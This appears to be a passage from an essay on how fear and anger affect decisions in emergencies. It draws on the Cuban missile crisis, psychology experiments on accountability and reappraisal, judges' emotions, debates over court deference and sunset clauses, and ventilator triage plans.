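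Robert Kennedy later wrote that if the president's advisers had had to decide within twenty-four hours during the Cuban missile crisis, they would have chosen a far more dangerous course. The tapes of the first day support him, although they also show that he was more warlike than his memoir suggests. They can't show why the delay helped. The advisers may have calmed down, but they also had new photographs, a new option and a more pessimistic estimate of what bombing would achieve. A calm group given the same information might have changed its mind just as much. The delay was possible only because the Soviets didn't know that Washington had found the missiles. It also had a drawback, because work on the missile sites continued.

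During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy was more cautious on 27 October than on 16 October, and he had more reason to fear a nuclear war. Anger at Khrushchev's deception may have driven the first reaction, and fear may then have brought restraint. The psychologist James Blight has argued that fear of an accidental war taught both leaders to be careful. This fits what happened, but nobody measured their feelings, and a leader who became more cautious as the danger grew may have been responding to the danger itself rather than to fear.

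Luck also played a part. The Americans did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, or that they numbered about 40,000, several times the American estimate. An air strike followed by an invasion might have met a nuclear response. The blockade was risky too, because American ships used practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A policy with a one in ten chance of disaster will still usually end well, so Kennedy's reasons for doubting the air strike are better evidence that he decided well than the peaceful outcome is.

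### Groupthink and its critics

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis compared the missile crisis with the Bay of Pigs, a disastrous invasion of Cuba by exiles that Kennedy had approved eighteen months earlier, with several of the same advisers. Janis thought the outcomes differed because of how the group worked. He used "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close-knit group want so much to agree that they stop examining the alternatives. They keep their doubts to themselves and assume that the group is morally right. He thought this was more likely when the group was under stress and cut off from outsiders, and its leader had made his own preference clear. In the missile crisis, by contrast, Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that his advisers would speak more freely.

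Critics object that Janis chose cases whose endings he already knew. Someone who looks for silenced doubts behind a fiasco will usually find some, and may not look as hard behind a success. The psychologist Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs using records unavailable to Janis. He argued that Kennedy's concern about the political damage from cancelling the invasion explained the decision better than a wish for harmony did. If so, Kennedy may have known the risks and accepted them for a bad reason, and a more open discussion might not have changed his mind.

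Experiments only partly support Janis's theory of groupthink. Close-knit groups have not reliably made worse decisions than groups of strangers. The evidence is stronger that groups consider fewer options when the leader states a preference early. That part of the theory also fits the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy said he would take out the missiles and most of the discussion was about how to do it.

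Kennedy's advisers began by leaning towards an air strike, but many of them moved away from it. Going by the jury research that Sunstein describes, in which discussion made groups more extreme, their discussions should have strengthened their support for a strike. But the jurors were judging a fixed set of facts, while the advisers kept receiving new ones. The advisers also had six days, and some of them had doubted the air strike from the beginning and kept saying so.

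## Safeguards for people and institutions deciding in emergencies

President Kennedy had six days to reconsider bombing Cuba, but the official has only until evening. She can't count on being calm by then, so she needs safeguards that work while she is still frightened and angry. *Emotions and Decision Making* divides the remedies psychologists have tested into those that weaken an emotion and those that keep it from affecting the decision. Institutions can also have someone else check what she does, or settle part of the decision before the emergency.

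### Expecting to explain a decision

In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) tested whether accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgements, changes how people judge. Much as in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment, participants watched an angering or a neutral video and then judged unrelated negligence cases. Some took part anonymously, while others expected to explain their judgements to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know, as Drexler (2009) describes in *Science of Decisions*.

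Anger made the anonymous participants blame and punish people more severely, and they considered fewer of the relevant facts. The accountable participants were just as angry, but their anger did not make them more punitive. Expecting to answer for their judgements apparently led them to look harder at the facts of each case and to set their anger aside as irrelevant. Accountability therefore works differently from playing Tetris, which may simply have ended people's anger in Gummerum and colleagues' experiment.

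According to Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, people who have to justify their views tend to adopt their audience's view when they know it, because that takes the least effort. People who have already committed themselves mostly look for arguments to defend their position. People are more self-critical when they don't know the audience's views and haven't yet taken a position, because they have to prepare for objections from any side.

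Officials are often in a worse position than the participants in Lerner and colleagues' experiment. If a minister announced at noon that he wanted arrests, the official knows what he hopes to hear. It would be better for her to justify her decision to a judge whose views she doesn't know, provided she knows about the review before she decides. She also can't dismiss her anger at the bombing the way participants could dismiss theirs once they thought about its source, an unrelated video. This was a single experiment on emotional carry-over, a field in which several well-known effects have shrunk or vanished in larger studies.

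Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without making their judgements more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, imagine forecasters who are equally good at recognising a danger but differ in how many false alarms they will accept to avoid missing one. The official's threshold for detaining somebody was 25 per cent when she counted leaving an accomplice free as three times as bad as locking up an innocent person. Suppose she expects to lose her job over a missed accomplice but not over a wrongful detention, and losing it matters to her as much as six wrongful detentions. Missing an accomplice now counts nine times as much as a wrongful detention, so fear for her job lowers her threshold to 10 per cent, just as fear of the bomb lowered it earlier.

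One response is to judge her by how she reached the decision (process accountability) rather than by how it turned out (outcome accountability). That avoids punishing her for bad luck, but Tetlock and Mellers warn that checks on process can turn into rituals in which people try to look rigorous. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with experienced professionals at several advertising agencies, found that accountability in a simulated meeting could lead them to favour information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Tetlock also said in an interview with Beck (2017) that a government with too many overseers can suffer from "analysis paralysis".

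### Changing the emotion

Telling an angry person not to be angry seldom works. People who try to suppress an emotion show it less but feel it about as strongly, and the effort makes them remember less about what provoked it. That is a serious problem for the official, who has twelve files to keep straight.

Reappraisal, which means changing how one interprets an event, has a better record. *Emotions and Decision Making* describes a study in which the psychologist Eran Halperin and his colleagues trained some Israelis in reappraisal and then asked about policy towards the Palestinians, who were seeking recognition at the United Nations. The trained participants supported conciliatory policies more, and aggressive ones less, than a control group did, both a week and five months later. The study is unusually relevant to crises because the emotions concerned a real conflict. It shows that reappraisal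 can change political opinions, though not that the new opinions were better.

The evidence on how reappraisal affects risk-taking is mixed. Renata Heilman and her colleagues had people either reappraise or suppress their feelings during a frightening or disgusting film, and only reappraisal reduced the film's effect on their choices in two gambling tasks. But in another study, people who habitually reappraised took more risks and responded less to changes in the probability and size of a loss. This would be a problem for someone whose decision depends on how likely a second bomb is.

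Distancing is a form of reappraisal in which people imagine an event as far away, or look at it as an outsider would. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* (2021) reports three preregistered studies of distancing with 1,483 participants. In the first, 370 Americans said how often they used distancing and how prone they were to fear and anger, then answered problems like the one about the 600 disease victims. Among people who seldom used distancing, fearful ones avoided gambles and angry ones preferred them. Among people who often used it, the pattern for fear reversed, and more fearful people took more risks.

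A second study repeated the result for fear but not for anger. The third study is the best test, because the researchers assigned people to think about something that frightened or angered them, from up close or from a distance. Neither the emotion nor its combination with distancing affected risk taking. In an unplanned analysis, distancing made people less afraid and more optimistic about risk.

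Reappraisal can mean checking whether an interpretation is right or merely making an event feel less important. If the official asks whether the man who lent the van could have been deceived, and the evidence suggests that he was, she has a good reason to be less angry with him. If she tells herself that today will seem unimportant in ten years, she may feel calmer whatever the evidence suggests. This second kind of reappraisal might help her deal with her landlord, but it would be a poor way to think about a bomb that could go off tomorrow.

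Naming the feeling is a quicker safeguard. In experiments by the neuroscientist Matthew Lieberman and his colleagues, people who chose a word such as "angry" for the expression on a photographed face showed less activity in the amygdala, a brain region that responds to threats. In a later study, people afraid of spiders approached a live tarantula. A week later, those who had put their fear into words as they approached sweated less near a tarantula than those who had used other methods, but they did not report less fear. None of these studies tested moral judgement.

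Naming a feeling might also help by making people notice where it comes from. In a well-known study, people were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but not if the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. Awareness doesn't always help, though. When experimenters made participants feel disgust, the participants were keener to get rid of their possessions, even after a direct warning about this effect. Maroney (2016), in *Emotion in the Behavior and Decision Making of Jurors and Judges*, cites evidence that an emotion can still influence mock jurors when they know it has nothing to do with the case. If the official says to herself "I am frightened of a second bomb", she has named a real danger, but she still has to work out how much weight to give it.

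### Judges and their emotions

Judges have more practice than most people at setting their feelings aside, and their profession expects it of them. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes wrote that the ideal judge has no fear, anger, hatred, love or compassion. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, tested real judges on hypothetical cases. In one, the judges had to decide whether a statute prohibited one way of altering a passport. Some read that the accused was trying to save his sick child, and others that a drug cartel had hired him as an assassin. His motives had no bearing on what the statute meant, but the judges' answers depended on them. The experiment changed how much the judges liked the man and did not isolate anger or fear, but it shows that feelings about a person can affect how judges interpret a law.

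The law professor Terry Maroney argues that judges should learn to regulate their emotions instead of denying them. In *The Emotionally Intelligent Judge* (2013), she points out that judges can't avoid upsetting cases, and that suppressing emotion uses mental effort they need for their work. Florida's Supreme Court removed one judge who had treated people abusively. His psychiatrist testified that he kept his emotions under such tight control that he periodically exploded.

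In her earlier work on angry judges, Maroney (2012) holds their anger to Aristotle's standard instead of condemning it outright. Anger can keep a judge's attention on misconduct and give her the courage to act. Some judges hesitated to punish police officers who had lied in court because they feared ruining careers or helping guilty defendants. Maroney thinks anger at the lying helped these judges do what was right.

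She also gives an example of justified anger that went wrong. A lawyer had repeatedly evaded orders to hand over documents in a complicated civil case. The judge shouted that he had four times ordered him to produce 58 documents. When the lawyer began to explain that the judge had not ordered all 58 four times, which was basically true, the judge dismissed the whole case. An appeal court reversed the dismissal. The judge's anger at the lawyer was fitting, but it stopped him from hearing a fact he needed.

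Maroney recommends that judges work out in advance what makes them angry and whether it should. A judge in Los Angeles made a list that included lateness, ringing phones and incompetent lawyers. He decided to let some of these go, since he was sometimes late himself. Making a similar list before a crisis could help the official. She might note, for example, that evasive answers enrage her even when people are only embarrassed.

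Maroney's case for the value of emotion relies partly on evidence from the trolley experiments and psychopathy, which is weaker than she suggests. She also says that anger makes people think less carefully, but the meta-analysis of 39 studies found no such general effect. Her practical advice depends less on these points. However, most of the evidence for it comes from people who are not judges, and she says reliable data on how emotion affects judges' decisions are still lacking.

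### Whether courts should defer in an emergency

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that courts can compensate for an official's failure to control her own fear. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they defend the view that constitutional limits should loosen in an emergency so that the executive can act quickly. Their opponents want the same rules to apply at all times, though those rules may allow stronger measures when the danger is greater. In practice, the two sides disagree about how closely judges should examine what the executive does.

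Civil libertarians give two main reasons for examining emergency measures closely. The first is that governments gain powers during each emergency and never fully give them back. Posner and Vermeule reply that nobody has explained what would prevent those powers from shrinking again, and that executive power may have grown for other reasons, such as new technology. The second is that frightened people support excessive measures, so ordinary legal limits should restrain them. Posner and Vermeule answer that people can't easily set aside their own panic, and that there is little evidence that laws or institutions can control it for them. They add that fear can improve a decision by making people notice a danger and act on it.

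In a 2004 reply to critics, Posner and Vermeule suggest that people who support stronger security after an attack may simply have reassessed the harms involved. A survey by Huddy and colleagues partly fits this explanation, because support for domestic security measures was associated with expecting another attack, not with anxiety. But Americans greatly overestimated the danger after September 11, so a reassessment based on their estimates would have been unreliable.

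### Vivid dangers and forgotten odds

Fear may also make people ignore the odds. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad the outcome would be and give too little thought to how likely it is. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary study that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, or of a $20 penalty. The table gives the median answers.

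| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |

When the outcome was 99 times as likely, people offered 18 times as much to avoid the penalty but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. Similar experiments have used the risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. The questions were hypothetical, and some people may have been willing to pay to avoid the dread of waiting for a shock, since that dread could be nearly as bad at 1 per cent as at 99. This dread may be a good reason to pay, but it can't justify locking up somebody else.

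Probability neglect means giving too little weight to the odds of a danger, which is different from overestimating them. In the official's calculation, detaining all twelve people was worthwhile if the chance of a second attack was above 6 per cent. She might correctly put it at 2 per cent and detain them anyway, because she keeps picturing the station. Better intelligence would not help if she ignores the figure. Requiring her to write down both the probability and the downsides of acting might help, since Sunstein expects people to pay more attention to the odds when they can see the downsides of ignoring them. American law already requires something similar of some regulators, who must show that a risk is significant before they act on it.

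One weakness of the requirement is that sometimes nobody can assign a probability, and Sunstein notes that concentrating on the worst case may then be reasonable. On the morning of the bombing, the official may not know whether the chance of another attack is closer to 2 per cent or 20 per cent. If so, she should say this in her order and review the order as soon as she knows more.

Vivid dangers can also correct people's tendency to underreact. People buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and give it up as their memories fade, although the risk remains. Sunstein argues in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that reminding people of real disasters can lead them to protect themselves. This supports Posner and Vermeule's claim that fear can be useful, but it doesn't support leaving frightened officials unsupervised. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that overreaction is especially likely when people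 will get credit for responding, as politicians usually do after an attack.

### The critics' reply

Posner and Vermeule's argument for reweighing liberty against security in emergencies is weakest when the people who gain security are not those who lose their liberty. The law professor David Cole has made this criticism of American policy after September 11, when the government detained many foreigners, who could not vote. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, Posner and Vermeule doubt that democracy neglects such people more in emergencies than at other times, and think courts are less able to correct the neglect during an emergency. Even if they are right, the majority's willingness to impose a burden is not enough to justify it when it falls on the same minority in every emergency.

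In 1942, the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent to leave the West Coast and interned them. About two-thirds were American citizens. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in 1944. A congressional commission later blamed the exclusion and internment on racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. In 2011, the Justice Department admitted that its lawyers had withheld a naval intelligence report from the Court. The report had found that only a small minority of Japanese Americans might be dangerous. Courts often defer to the executive because it knows more about the danger, but they may then never learn what it knows.

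The case also supports Posner and Vermeule's argument, since the judges could have protected a frightened country's victims but did not. But a British case sixty years later suggests what courts can do well. After September 11, Parliament allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In December 2004, Britain's highest court ruled by eight to one that this was incompatible with human rights law. Most of the judges accepted the government's view that there was an emergency. They objected that the government was not detaining British suspects, who could be just as dangerous.

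A court that estimates danger badly may still recognise when a government treats similar people differently without a good reason. This is close to the test of consistency, which doesn't require a judge to know how likely the next attack is. But the ruling came three years late for some detainees. *Holmes on Emergencies* describes this as a common cycle, in which courts first defer to a government's claim of emergency and later reassert themselves. It also considers how to make the cycle faster.

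Emergencies also change what is politically possible. Tushnet (2004) responded to Posner and Vermeule in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*. Their reply, *Emergencies and political change*, takes up his point that the new possibilities can be bad, and adds that upheaval can also free a government to make overdue reforms. Both points are plausible, which is a reason to ask how easily a country can undo what it did in an emergency. Bradley (2013) describes the related worry that emergency measures become precedents that distort the law in normal times.

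### Powers that lapse

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed letting the executive use emergency powers, including detention, on its own authority for a week or two after a major attack. The powers would then lapse unless the legislature renewed them every two months, each time by a larger majority.

| Renewal | Share of votes needed | Votes needed to block it in a chamber of 100 |
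|---|---|---|
| First | More than 50% | 50 |
| Second | 60% | 41 |
| Third | 70% | 31 |
| Later ones | 80% | 21 |

Ackerman also wanted the government to compensate innocent people it had detained. His proposal allows for Posner and Vermeule's point that the executive must move fast at first, and relies on legislators to reconsider as their fear fades. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a majority for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60 per cent for later ones.

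A high voting threshold gives little protection while nearly everybody is afraid. The House of Representatives passed the Patriot Act, which widened police and surveillance powers after September 11, by 357 votes to 66. That is 84 per cent, more than Ackerman would require even for the latest renewals. In a long emergency, his plan could also let a fifth of the legislature end powers that the country still needed, or threaten to do so to win unrelated concessions.

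Vermeule rejects the charge that fear leads legislators to give the executive whatever it wants. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking*, he studied three laws that followed terrorist attacks: the Patriot Act, the American authorisation of military force passed three days after September 11, and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006. The British case supports him. The government asked for power to hold suspects without charge for 90 days, and the House of Commons allowed only 28. The American authorisation is weaker evidence for his view. Congress narrowed the White House's text but set no expiry date, and presidents were still relying on it more than twenty years later.

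Ordinary sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, have a mixed record. After bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in 1974, the British Parliament passed a temporary law within a few days that allowed the police to hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days. It kept renewing or replacing the law until a permanent one took over about 26 years later. Sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two, with one short gap, until they lapsed in March 2020. Britain's later 28-day limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge also needed regular renewal. It lapsed in January 2011, and the limit went back to 14 days.

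So emergency laws do sometimes lapse, but these examples give no reason to expect them to lapse soon. Ackerman's rising majorities might have made a difference in Britain, because the Labour opposition voted against renewing the 1974 law for much of the 1980s and held far more than a fifth of the seats. That might not have been better, since the Irish Republican Army was still setting off bombs. Even when a renewal passes, ministers have had to explain why they still need the power.

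### Deciding beforehand

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that leaders escape control by claiming there is no time to think. In her view, people can act quickly without giving up thought, because they can do much of the thinking beforehand and store it as habit or rule. Someone who has learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation, for example, doesn't have to work out during an emergency how hard to press on the chest, because she has practised what other people worked out years earlier. Scarry sees a constitutional rule that only the legislature can take a country to war as a similar safeguard, which people agreed on when they were not under attack.

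Expert intuition also depends on practice, but a rule can help someone who has never faced the situation before. Rules are harder to apply to most political emergencies than to resuscitation, which is much the same every time.

New York State's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic assigned the decisions to a triage officer or committee rather than the doctor treating the patient. Hospitals were to exclude patients who were very unlikely to survive, then rank the others by a score that measures how badly six organ systems are failing. They were to reassess patients after 48 and 120 hours, and could move a ventilator from someone who was not improving to someone with a better chance of survival.

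Such a plan protects against several failures that emotion can cause. A doctor's pity for one patient or anger at another has less influence when she doesn't decide who gets the machine. Staff have less to keep in mind, and two similar patients are more likely to get the same treatment. The public can also argue about the rules before anyone knows whose relative will be disadvantaged by them.

Covid-19 differed from the pandemic the plan was designed for. Many patients needed a ventilator for much longer than 120 hours, so a lack of improvement by then was a weaker sign of whether they would recover. In 2021, the physician Robert Raschke and his colleagues tested the organ-failure score on 675 ventilated patients with Covid-19 pneumonia. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the score would identify the one who died only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for age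 alone and 50 per cent for guessing at random. Some hospitals also ran short of dialysis equipment and trained staff, which a plan for ventilators could not fix.

Planners can also write unjust rules when they are calm. A 2010 plan in Alabama suggested that people with severe intellectual disabilities might be poor candidates for ventilators. Disability groups complained in 2020, and the state withdrew the plan. The complaint came in time because the plan was public, whereas nobody could have challenged the same judgement if a doctor had made it silently at a bedside.

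A plan therefore needs to state the facts it relies on and name someone who can change it if those facts turn out to be wrong. A government also has to be willing to use its plan. New York never put its guidelines into effect in the spring of 2020, even though its hospitals were overwhelmed. The official's ministry could have decided years ago how strong the evidence for a detention must be, who reviews the detention and when it lapses, but not how to interpret a particular piece of evidence such as the borrowed van.

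### Which remedy, and how long to wait

The remedies work on different problems, and using the wrong one may do nothing.

| What goes wrong | What may help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anger about something else makes a suspect seem guiltier | Expecting to explain the decision to someone whose views are unknown | Anger about the case itself is harder to set aside |
| Anger depends on a mistaken view of what somebody did | Checking the reasons for it | An angry person may misread new evidence too |
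| Fear makes an attack seem likelier than it is | Distancing, or an estimate from someone less affected | It may make a real danger seem smaller |
| The odds drop out of the decision | Writing down the probability and the cost | Nobody may know the probability |
| There is too much to keep in mind | A protocol | Events may differ from the plan |
| A government singles out an unpopular group | Review by a court | Courts may defer until the danger has passed |
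| Powers outlast the danger | Expiry, with rising majorities for renewal | A minority may end powers that are still needed |

Delay seems to help with almost everything in the table, and some laws impose it. *Emotions and Decision Making* reports that most American states made people wait before buying a gun, and describes this as a protection against passing anger. In one experiment, anger changed people's decisions immediately but not after ten minutes. But people can stay angry for years, and the research on stress doesn't show that the official's working memory will recover while the danger lasts. The stronger reason for her to wait is that the police may learn more.

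She can estimate whether waiting is worth the risk. Suppose it is two in the afternoon, and she puts the chance of a second attack at 10 per cent. On her earlier figures, detaining all twelve people now has an expected benefit of 20 and a harm of 12, a net gain of 8. If an attack is equally likely at any time in the next forty hours, waiting until six o'clock reduces the benefit by a tenth, to 18. If the police can clear five people by then, without letting an accomplice go, the harm falls to 7 and the net gain rises to 11. If they clear two, the gain is 8, the same as acting now, and if they clear only one, it is 7. But if the police have reason to expect an attack during the evening rush hour, most of the benefit may be gone by six, and she would have to decide with the evidence she has.
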